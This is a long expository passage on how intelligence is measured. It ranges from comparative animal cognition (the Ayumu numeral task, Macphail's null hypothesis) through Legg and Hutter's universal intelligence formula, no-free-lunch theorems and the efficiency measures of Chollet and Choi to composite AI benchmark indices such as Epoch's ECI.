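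*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* recounts that other researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four kinds of parrot. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, were surprised to find that 18 macaques and baboons scored much like the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens, which have far smaller brains. These findings count against ranking species by brain size. They might also mean that the battery is too coarse to distinguish the species, since on many of its tasks an animal that guesses is right a third or half of the time.

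### Ayumu's numerals

A chimpanzee named Ayumu seemed to beat people outright on a test that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007. Ayumu was born in 2000 at Kyoto University's primate institute, where his mother, Ai, had already learned to use numerals. In the test, five of the numerals 1 to 9 flash up on a touch screen and then turn into white squares, which the participant has to touch in numerical order. Someone touching the squares at random would succeed on average once in 120 tries.

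Science News' *Chimp Champ* reported that Ayumu and a group of university students each succeeded about 80 percent of the time when the numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for a person's eyes to scan the screen, the students' success rate fell to 40 percent, while Ayumu's stayed close to 80.

Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, but the students hadn't practised. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, trained two people, who then matched him. In a blog post, *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins (2024) withdraws his earlier praise of Ayumu and adds that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students who did better than the chimpanzee. The 2007 comparison therefore doesn't show that Ayumu's memory was better than people's, at least for five numerals.

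It is less clear how people and chimpanzees compare on longer sequences. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, turned the task into an online game and recorded about 16,500 attempts by some 170 people. They picked out 66 good players who came close to Ayumu's score on five numerals at 210 milliseconds, though the game was easier because it always used the numerals 1 to 5 with no gaps. With nine numerals, players succeeded in 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player succeeded 18 percent of the time. Chimpanzees in Kyoto reportedly succeed 80 percent of the time with eight. But half of the online players had made no more than 24 attempts in total, so lack of practice could again explain much of the gap.

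Matsuzawa, in *Primate Memory*, says that no human has equalled Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals, even after long training. He means a different version of the test, in which the numerals stay visible until the participant touches the first one. People can do this too, but they typically study the screen for ten to twenty seconds first. Matsuzawa thinks that our ancestors had a memory like Ayumu's and lost it as they gained language. Roberts and Quillinan looked for one sign of such a trade-off by testing whether people do better with symbols that mean nothing to them. Their players did worse, perhaps because the symbols were unfamiliar.

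Part of Ayumu's advantage may be faster input. Chimpanzees fix their gaze on more points per second than people do. In the online game, people did worse when the numerals were further apart, which suggests that they were trying to look at each in turn. A chimpanzee that takes in the screen faster could see more of the numerals before they vanish, and so recall more of them even if its memory is no better than ours.

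Other memory tests don't favour chimpanzees. Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, which keeps information available while a mind uses it, compared with about seven for adult humans. They base this partly on nut cracking at Bossou in Guinea, where a chimpanzee has to combine a stone anvil, a nut and a stone hammer. A quarter of the chimpanzees there never learn, despite watching others do it daily. Some put the nut on the anvil and hit it with a fist, and others put it on the ground and hit it with a stone. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, where tree roots serve as fixed anvils, all of them learn.

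However, two looks too low as a general limit. In a 2019 experiment, chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already tried. The best of them remembered at least four, and one young chimpanzee more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. One well-trained young chimpanzee could take in a screen of numerals remarkably fast, as originally claimed, but there is no good evidence that chimpanzees in general have better short-term memory than people.

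### Macphail's hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail thought that most reported differences between animal minds would turn out like Ayumu's. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. He attributed the differences in their test results to *contextual variables* such as perception, movement and motivation. An animal may fail a test because it can't see the signal, can't work the lever or doesn't much want the reward. Perception concerns input and movement concerns output, so his hypothesis implies that a goldfish and a chimpanzee have equally capable algorithms for general problem-solving.

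His best example is disappointment. Rats that ran down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed abruptly when the reward dropped to 16, and then ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish that swam for 40 worms didn't slow at all when the reward dropped to four. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations and fish don't. But rats don't slow down in some versions of the test either, such as when the reward changes from strong to weak sugar water. Bitterman later showed that goldfish can link two things they have seen together, such as a colour and a line, an ability he had thought they lacked.

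In 1981, pigeons did much worse than rats in a maze with several arms, where the animal has to remember which arms it has already emptied. Four years later, another team made small changes to the maze and the training, and its pigeons did as well as the earlier rats.

Macphail made an exception for people, who he thought had the same general intelligence as other vertebrates plus an inborn capacity for language. He also left specialised abilities out of the comparison. If one bird can learn songs and another can't, he would still count them as equally intelligent if they did equally well on everything else. This makes his hypothesis easier to defend, because critics can't cite an animal's most impressive talents as evidence against it.

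Macphail's null hypothesis is also hard to refute because he would accept that a species lacked an ability only if it failed repeatedly, under many levels of hunger and on many versions of the task. Thomas called this requirement unfair in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, because journals seldom publish failures.

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues reported on tests of 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, animals first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. They then faced a transparent tube, where they had to resist reaching straight for the food. Species differed widely, and those with larger brains tended to do better. Ravens later did about as well as great apes despite their much smaller brains, so brain size can't be the whole explanation.

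Macphail would reply that some animals had never met a transparent barrier. A 2018 study by Jayden van Horik and colleagues supports this explanation, finding that pheasants did better on such a task after practising on a different transparent obstacle. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) draws on a wider range of evidence from birds and concludes that species do differ, and that some animals do more than link events that occur together when they solve problems.

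Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, accept that no vertebrate has a kind of intelligence that others lack, but think that species differ in how carefully a researcher has to tailor a test before the animals succeed. That seems more plausible than complete equality, because an animal that needs the right reward, apparatus and training to solve a problem will solve fewer problems when nobody provides these conditions.

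### A general factor in animals

Even if species differ, they could still differ mostly on a single scale. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues used a combined score for many kinds of non-human primate, based on published experiments on problems such as tool use and learning when a rule has been reversed. Some species did better than others fairly consistently, and the score correlated more closely with total brain size than with brain size relative to the body. The experiments included no social tasks, the kind on which Herrmann's team found the largest gap between children and apes.

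Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland filled part of that gap in 2011. For 62 primate species, they counted published reports of tool use, new behaviour, learning from others, deception and getting at hidden food, and adjusted for how much researchers had studied each species. Species that scored high on one count tended to score high on the others, and one factor summarised all five well. Species that scored higher on this factor also tended to learn faster in the laboratory, which would be hard to explain if scientists were just reporting more clever behaviour in species they already thought were clever.

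A general factor across species is different from one within a species. Individual chimpanzees could have quite unrelated strengths even if a bigger brain raised a species' average on every task. Tomasello and Moll (2010) say that Herrmann's battery showed no general factor, but this is weak evidence against explaining the human lead by more "cerebral horsepower", as they take it to be.

In 2017, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the studies of individuals. They found results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but wanted researchers to check that the statistical factor predicts how well animals solve new problems. In a 2003 study of mice, for example, one factor explained 38 percent of the variance in five learning tasks. One factor would explain at least 20 percent even if the five tasks were unrelated, so 38 percent corresponds to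 an average correlation of only about 0.2.

Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues found much the same in a wider survey in 2020. They combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tasks, and the average was 0.19. If ten tests all correlated at that level, the first principal component would explain 27 percent of the variance, compared with 55 percent in the IQ example. Animal tests are often short, which increases measurement error and lowers correlations, so the true average correlation is probably higher. Still, a single score loses more information about a mouse or a bird than about a person.

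Researchers sometimes combine a chimpanzee's results into a single score. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, a study of brain structure, averages chimpanzees' results on 13 tasks from the battery. Nine of the tasks are physical and four are social, so a chimpanzee that is good at the physical tasks gets a higher score than one that is equally good at the social tasks.

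The evidence for a general factor is strongest across primate species, which resemble one another in senses and body, as people do. Nobody has shown that an octopus could be ranked on the same factor.

### De Waal against the ladder

Ranking species goes back to Aristotle's ladder of nature, with humans at the top. Evolutionary theory replaced the ladder with a branching tree, and as Macphail acknowledged, no living species is higher or lower than another. De Waal argued that minds branch in the same way, with each species good at what its life requires, so it makes little sense to ask whether one is cleverer overall. Clark's nutcracker, a North American crow, for example, hides thousands of seeds each autumn and finds most of them months later, which few people could do.

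De Waal also thought that much of the apparent ranking of species by intelligence came from badly designed tests. Gibbons once seemed far less intelligent than other apes because they didn't pull in food with strings that lay on the ground. Their long, hooked hands are suited to gripping branches and can hardly pick things up from a flat surface. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height, and the gibbons solved the problem. Like Macphail, de Waal attributed an animal's failure to its outputs, but Macphail thought a better test would reveal the same general intelligence everywhere, while de Waal expected to find many kinds.

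Even closely related species can do better at different tasks. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* compares the two species on 16 tasks. Read and colleagues report that chimpanzees did better at understanding physical causes and bonobos at understanding social ones.

Human adults outperform chimpanzees at language, arithmetic, teaching, long-range planning and nearly everything else that technology depends on, and the chimpanzees' three wins over toddlers hardly change that. The gap appears early. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children and chimpanzees a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of the eight groups of three- and four-year-olds, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught and copied one another and shared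 the rewards.

De Waal could accept all of this, because technology is one way of life among many. But technology has given people power over the habitats of nearly every other large animal, which is a practical reason to weight it heavily. With that weight, humans rank far above chimpanzees under any reasonable choice of tasks. Much of the lead comes from learning what earlier people worked out, and Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few of the skills that set humans apart. Technology can't be used to rank other animals, though, because it is almost no help in judging whether a gibbon is cleverer than a nutcracker.

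## One score for every possible agent

Giving technology a heavy weight ranks humans above chimpanzees, but someone has to choose that weight. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) tried to avoid such choices by deriving the weights from the theory of computation. They wanted a score that would suit a fly, a dog, a person or a chess program equally well. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

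### The formula

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and its *environment* is everything it deals with. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, which is a number between 0 and 1. Rewards replace instructions because some agents, such as cats, can't understand a goal explained in words. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and keeps both coins after a right guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a few rounds and change the guess.

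An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| μ | An environment |
| Σ | Add up the results for all computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour a program could reproduce |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
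| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |

K measures complexity. A program that prints a trillion zeros can be very short, because it only repeats one instruction. A program that prints a particular list of a trillion coin toss results will almost certainly be about as long as the list. Environments involving chance still count as computable, since a program can work out the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result.

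Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, because the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests reward the same preference. Test-takers who are asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 are expected to answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58.

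Suppose that only two environments exist, a maze with a K of 3 and a card game with a K of 5. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent B expects the reverse. The maze has a weight of 1/8 and the card game 1/32, so the scores are

A: 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119

B: 0.2/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.053.

Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the most obvious pattern. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A basic learning program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation beats both. It fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for changing its action from last time, so a program that also remembers its last two actions scores higher.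 Planning two steps ahead helps further, for example at a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward every turn and climbing gives none until the ride down.

Legg and Hutter didn't know where a person would rank on this scale. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, so they thought people might not score very high compared with some learning programs.

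### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A maze takes fewer bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for mazes than in one without. Legg and Hutter call the computer that runs the programs the *reference machine*, and changing it can change the ranking of agents.

| | K of maze | K of card game | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
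| Original reference machine | 3 | 5 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| Another reference machine | 5 | 3 | 0.053 | 0.119 |

B now leads by the margin that A had before, though neither agent has changed.

This dependence matters here because each bit of change in K doubles or halves a weight. Two bits were enough to reverse A and B. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to K. Mathematicians often treat that as harmless, because a few hundred extra bits hardly matter for very long programs. But a translator 100 bits long could change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

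Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the order of agents can change with the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* and concluded that the score is "entirely subjective". They studied AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

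To make AIXI fail, Leike and Hutter imagine an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and gives full reward forever otherwise. They choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that the environment gets, say, 99 percent of the total weight. With that weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They can also give most of the weight to an environment that stops all rewards as soon as the agent does anything. An agent that does nothing then comes as close as they like to the highest possible intelligence score.

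The usual defence is that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only simple reference machines, and expected that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also reported that the order of their simple agents did not depend much on which natural machine was chosen. This defence needs a definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily each machine can imitate the others, but found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another proposal is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but that standard also has to be chosen.

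Requiring short translators would not rule out all the bad machines anyway. According to Leike and Hutter's figures, translating from a standard machine to one that favours a given strategy to within 0.01 takes at most 7 bits. The translator in the other direction is longer, but the part that depends on the strategy is only as long as the strategy's description, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

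The defence works for extreme comparisons. A random agent would rank above one that learns only on a contrived machine, but A and B could swap ranks between two ordinary machines. So the formula can rank a general learner above a chess computer. People most want a ranking for capable agents with different strengths, but there the order depends on the choice of machine.

Dominance, which compares agents without weights, doesn't help here either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents would act differently at some point, there is an environment that leads both of them to that point, then rewards one action forever and the other never. Another environment does the opposite. So even an agent that does nothing is best in some environment. Dominance can hold between minds only on a limited list of tasks, such as the sixteen in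 the ape experiment.

Critics also object to favouring simple environments so strongly. An environment whose description is 20 bits longer than another's counts for about a millionth as much. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. Preferring simple explanations is a good rule for a learner choosing between theories, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more, just as a doctor's skill with colds shouldn't outweigh skill with cancer.

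Dobrev (2013), in *Comparison between the two definitions of AI*, proposes scoring a program by its average success in a finite set of test worlds, all generated by machines of one fixed size. A program that moves at random scores 0.5, and one that scores above 0.7 counts as artificial intelligence. This removes the steep weighting, but the size of the machines, the length of a program's life and the pass mark are all choices, and Dobrev calls the 0.7 largely arbitrary. A program could also pass by memorising answers for the test worlds.

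### No free lunch

Some critics say that no agent can be generally intelligent. They rely on the *no free lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. In the pair's own rough summary, quoted by the blogger drjo in *Adams’ Puddle*, any two algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

For example, a forecaster has seen the weather on two days, each either sunny or wet, and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-day sequences. Always predicting the same weather as the day before is right in four of them, and always predicting the opposite is right in the other four. Every other rule is also right in four, because any two days can be followed by either sunny or wet weather, and a rule can predict only one.

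The theorems assume that every problem counts equally. Dobrev points out that every continuation is then equally likely, whatever has happened so far, so experience is useless. Suppose instead that weather tends to persist. Three sunny days in a row have a probability of 1/4, as do three wet days in a row, and the other six three-day sequences have a probability of 1/12 each. Predicting the same weather as yesterday is then right two times in three, while predicting the opposite is right one time in three.

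Counting all problems equally also gives nearly all the weight to noise. Fewer than one in a thousand long strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, so almost none has a pattern worth finding. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for real situations, because our world is full of structure. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if simpler patterns are more likely, some algorithms classify things better than others, though the best ones are not practical to compute. Legg and Hutter gave critics of their formula the same reply, since the formula doesn't weight environments equally.

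This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence is impossible, but it doesn't show that there is one right way to measure intelligence. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) says that the theorem's practical importance depends on which problems the real world contains and how well a learner's built-in assumptions fit them. For example, a forest has plenty of structure, but the desert ant's way of navigating would fail there.

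Another form of the theorem doesn't depend on averages. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) discusses results showing that every learner fails on some task that another learner can master. For example, given any program that predicts the next bit in a sequence, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program is wrong every time, but another program that contains a copy of it could predict every bit by reversing the copy's predictions.

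So no program can be the best learner everywhere, even in a world full of patterns. How much this matters depends on how often a learner meets a task designed to defeat it. The obvious description of such a task includes the whole program it defeats, so if that program is large, Legg and Hutter's formula would usually give the task a tiny weight. Such tasks are rare in nature but much more common in competition, where an opponent can study how a player thinks.

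### The same task through different senses

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score from a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the late 1990s, is an earlier and simpler test in which people continue sequences of letters. A computable variant of K sets the difficulty of each question. For example, the next letter after a, a, z, c, y, e, x is g, because the sequence alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. These questions have a sound measure of difficulty, but they cover only one kind of problem. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small program that did fairly well on many IQ tests without being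 intelligent in any ordinary sense.

A test for all minds also has to let each one receive the questions and give answers. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would give every subject the same task and change only the *interface*, the form in which the subject receives information and gives answers. A person might see coloured squares on a screen, while a program receives a string of characters. The interface mustn't reveal part of the solution or hide anything the task requires.

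A test can underestimate people whose output is limited. Kate Allatt had locked-in syndrome, in which someone is conscious but almost completely paralysed. Others assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had also thought vegetative, answered yes-or-no questions by imagining things while a scanner recorded his brain activity. Neither could have answered any question on an ordinary IQ test, even one they found easy.

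The speed of a test needs adjusting too. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguish how long the subject can see a question from how long it has to answer. If speed isn't part of the ability being tested, both times should suit the subject. A tester who knows nothing about a subject can start with very fast exchanges and slow down if the subject does badly. Starting slowly would be impractical because some subjects might take seconds and others weeks.

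They define the fair score as the best one a subject achieves under any combination of timing and level of detail. Suppose a patient scores 0 when answering aloud within ten seconds, 0.3 when blinking within a minute and 0.8 when blinking with no time limit. The patient's fair score is 0.8. Testers can never try every combination, so the measured score is usually too low. It can also be too high, because a long search for the right interface may train the subject, and the test would then measure what the subject could learn rather than what it could already do.

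The search becomes harder as the tester knows less about the agent. A tester knows that food works as a reward for an animal, but may not know what an unfamiliar machine is trying to achieve. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a test for every mind in the physical world is only a theoretical idea, but that universal tests may be feasible in restricted settings such as simple simulated worlds.

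Taking the best score removes, as far as possible, the effect of the speed and type of a subject's input and output. That is right for a doctor who wants to know whether a silent patient can reason, but it would be wrong for choosing someone to shout a warning when a car approaches, because a good answer ten minutes later is useless.

### Twenty people against a simple program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified universal test to 20 people and a learning program. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates it after every turn.

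Each environment was a small network of cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it in repeating patterns, leaving rewards and penalties in the cells they visited. The player could see the whole network but had to work out which character was which, then follow Good and avoid Evil. People saw the cells and characters as coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a symbol such as a skull would have identified Evil. Each player made 350 moves across seven environments, which had three to nine cells each. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a player moving at random could expect an average of 0.

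| | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |

The program did slightly better than people, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Neither was reliably better at any network size. Both did worse when the characters' movements were more complex, and the effect was stronger for the program (a correlation of −0.44, compared with −0.26 for people).

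The researchers didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to capture the real difference between it and people. They thought the main fault was the choice of environments. The test favoured simple ones, which leave little room for rich interaction. A better test would include more social situations and more problems where knowledge from one helps with the next. They also listed several advantages the program had, including that they had tuned it by trying 400 combinations of settings on similar environments, while the people had no such preparation. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later wrote that the prototype might still be universal, in the sense that anyone could take it, but that it didn't measure intelligence properly.

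With only 20 people, the experiment couldn't have detected a modest difference. Based on the published statistics, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from a lead of about 0.05 for people to a lead of about 0.09 for the program. But people didn't win by the wide margin you would expect from a test of general intelligence.

A universal test was meant to replace human judgement about which abilities matter. When the scores conflicted with that judgement, the researchers rejected the test and proposed new weights. This was reasonable, because a measure of intelligence is not much use if it gives a person and a small table of numbers about the same score. But it means that the weights for a universal test come partly from what people already believe about intelligence. Someone who accepted the original weights could say that the test worked, and that people are no better than Q-learning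 at finding short repeating patterns in an unfamiliar world.

### Measuring how efficiently a mind learns

Legg and Hutter's formula measures how well an agent succeeds, but not how efficiently. The lookup-table machine that Block described could score highly if its table covered enough environments, and Legg and Hutter say they don't care how inefficient it would be. Two other definitions include efficiency.

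The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His score for each task is the difficulty of generalizing beyond what the system has already encountered, divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience.

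Suppose three programs reach the same level at a new game whose difficulty is 50 on some common scale. Program A starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge and needs 90 units of practice, so it scores 50/100, or 0.5. Program B also starts with 10 units but needs 990 units of practice, so it scores 50/1,000, or 0.05. Program C has 990 units of knowledge built in and needs only 10 units of practice. It also scores 0.05, although it learns the game fastest. A foal that can walk soon after birth would likewise get little credit for walking, because evolution supplied most of the skill.

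Chollet avoids the problem with reference machines by not claiming that his score applies to every possible mind. The score covers a chosen range of tasks, each with a weight, and he held that comparisons make sense only between systems that share a range and have similar prior knowledge. He chose a human range, and the ARC-AGI puzzles he designed use coloured grids and rely on basic knowledge that people have early in life, such as what an object is.

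Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, measures efficiency by the size of the system instead of the amount of training. Its *intelligence density* is

log₂ N / C,

where N is the number of different outputs a system can produce that can't be predicted from one another, and C is the length in bits of the program and data needed to specify it. Choi uses this to separate memorising from knowing. A table of the products of single-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits, so its density is 6.6/700, or about 0.01. A table for 100 by 100 needs about 14 bits for each of its 10,000 entries, which lowers the density to about 0.0001. (Choi allows only 7 bits, which is too few for a product such as 99 × 99, but the density falls sharply either way.) A multiplication program stays the same size however long the numbers are, so its density keeps rising. On this definition, the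 program knows multiplication and the table has only memorised some of it.

Two systems can therefore give identical answers and still be rated differently. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length needs roughly twice as many parts to add numbers twice as long, so its density stays about constant. Choi says that the circuit computes sums without knowing addition. Comparing systems this way takes their algorithms into account, as Block wanted, and explains why memorised answers seem less intelligent than a general method.

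Ranking systems by density gives odd results, though. Choi assigns a density of 0.25 to a single logic gate, which combines two bits into one. That is about 25 times the density of the small multiplication table. A multiplication program 1,000 bits long would have a density of about 0.007 for single-digit numbers, slightly below the table's, and about 6.6 for thousand-digit numbers. Choi says the important thing is how density changes as the problems grow, and that intelligence is always relative to some domain, such as arithmetic, chess or language. A mind would therefore get something closer to a profile of scores than a single number.

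Each measure covers a different part of the nine-cell grid.

| Measure | Input and output | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Turns all types into symbols and leaves out speed, because the environment waits for each action | Counts how many turns learning takes, but not running time or design |
| Best score over interfaces | Chooses the type and speed that suit the subject | Judges only by results |
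| Chollet's efficiency | Depends on the chosen tasks | Counts prior knowledge and experience, but not running time |
| Choi's density | Counts different outputs, but not how fast they come | Counts the length of the program, but not running time |

A score that leaves out running time can rank a worse method first. The slow and fast methods of seating guests who have enemies produce the same seating plans, so the slow one has the higher density if its program is shorter.

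None of the four measures treats location as a separate factor. Legg and Hutter's formula defines the agent as a rule for choosing actions, separate from its environment. If a predator bites off an octopus's arm, the formula can represent the loss of reward and sensations, but not the loss of some of the neurons the octopus thinks with.

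## Whether AI benchmark scores reduce to one number

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence, so people compare AI models more roughly, by combining their results on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with agreed rules for marking. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes one such combined score, the Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November 2026 with a score of 65, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026).

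Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the nine benchmarks combined in version 4.1.1 of the index, including banking tasks, scientific programming and graduate-level science questions. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61, level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 53, level with Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of Sol. Another page from Artificial Analysis gives it 57. Rescaling alone can't explain how Astra's tie with Sol became a six-point lead, because two models that tie on one scale still tie when someone stretches or shifts it. The tests, their weights or the results must have changed.

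The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a competing overall score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol.

### A capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark

A plain average doesn't work well over long periods, because old and new models rarely take the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI to get around this. They give each AI model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two, a difficulty D and a slope α. Together these predict the model's score:

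predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. A steep slope means scores rise quickly around that point, as they would if all the questions were about equally hard. The table applies the formula to three imaginary benchmarks, using Ho and colleagues' estimates for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark (D = 0, α = 3) | Hard benchmark (D = 2, α = 3) | Hard and steep (D = 2, α = 6) |
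|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 99.2% | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 99.5% | 33% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 100.0% | 88% | 98% |

The easy benchmark can hardly tell the models apart, although the hard ones separate them well.

A computer adjusts all of these numbers together until the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. Even if an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, a third model that shares one with each can link them.

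The formula fits fairly well, accounting for an average of 71 percent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 percent on those with more than 40. The computer chose the numbers to fit these same scores, though, which makes a close match easier. A better test used *time horizons*, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues estimated the relationship between capability and time horizon from about 60 percent of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. Part of the match arises because newer models do better on both measures, but the combined number still predicts time horizon better than most single benchmarks do.

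Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe AI capabilities, and that they assumed one for simplicity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted at repairing software. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models tended to do better. Ho and colleagues also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. A computer calculates the difficulties and slopes, but people still set the weights indirectly when they decide which benchmarks to include.

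The size of a lead also depends on the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A high rank doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a job, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

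### What the general number misses

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for patterns in what the single number leaves out. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, estimated the missing scores from similar cases, and extracted principal components, as psychologists do with IQ tests. The first component captured about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that scored high on it was good at nearly everything.

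The second component was on the borderline of what chance could produce. Ho and colleagues describe it as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, but the benchmarks with the largest positive weights cover more than coding. They involve many-step tasks: office work, operating a computer's desktop and playing a factory-building game. Two tests of vision and one of very hard mathematics had large negative weights. A colleague who saw the list said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

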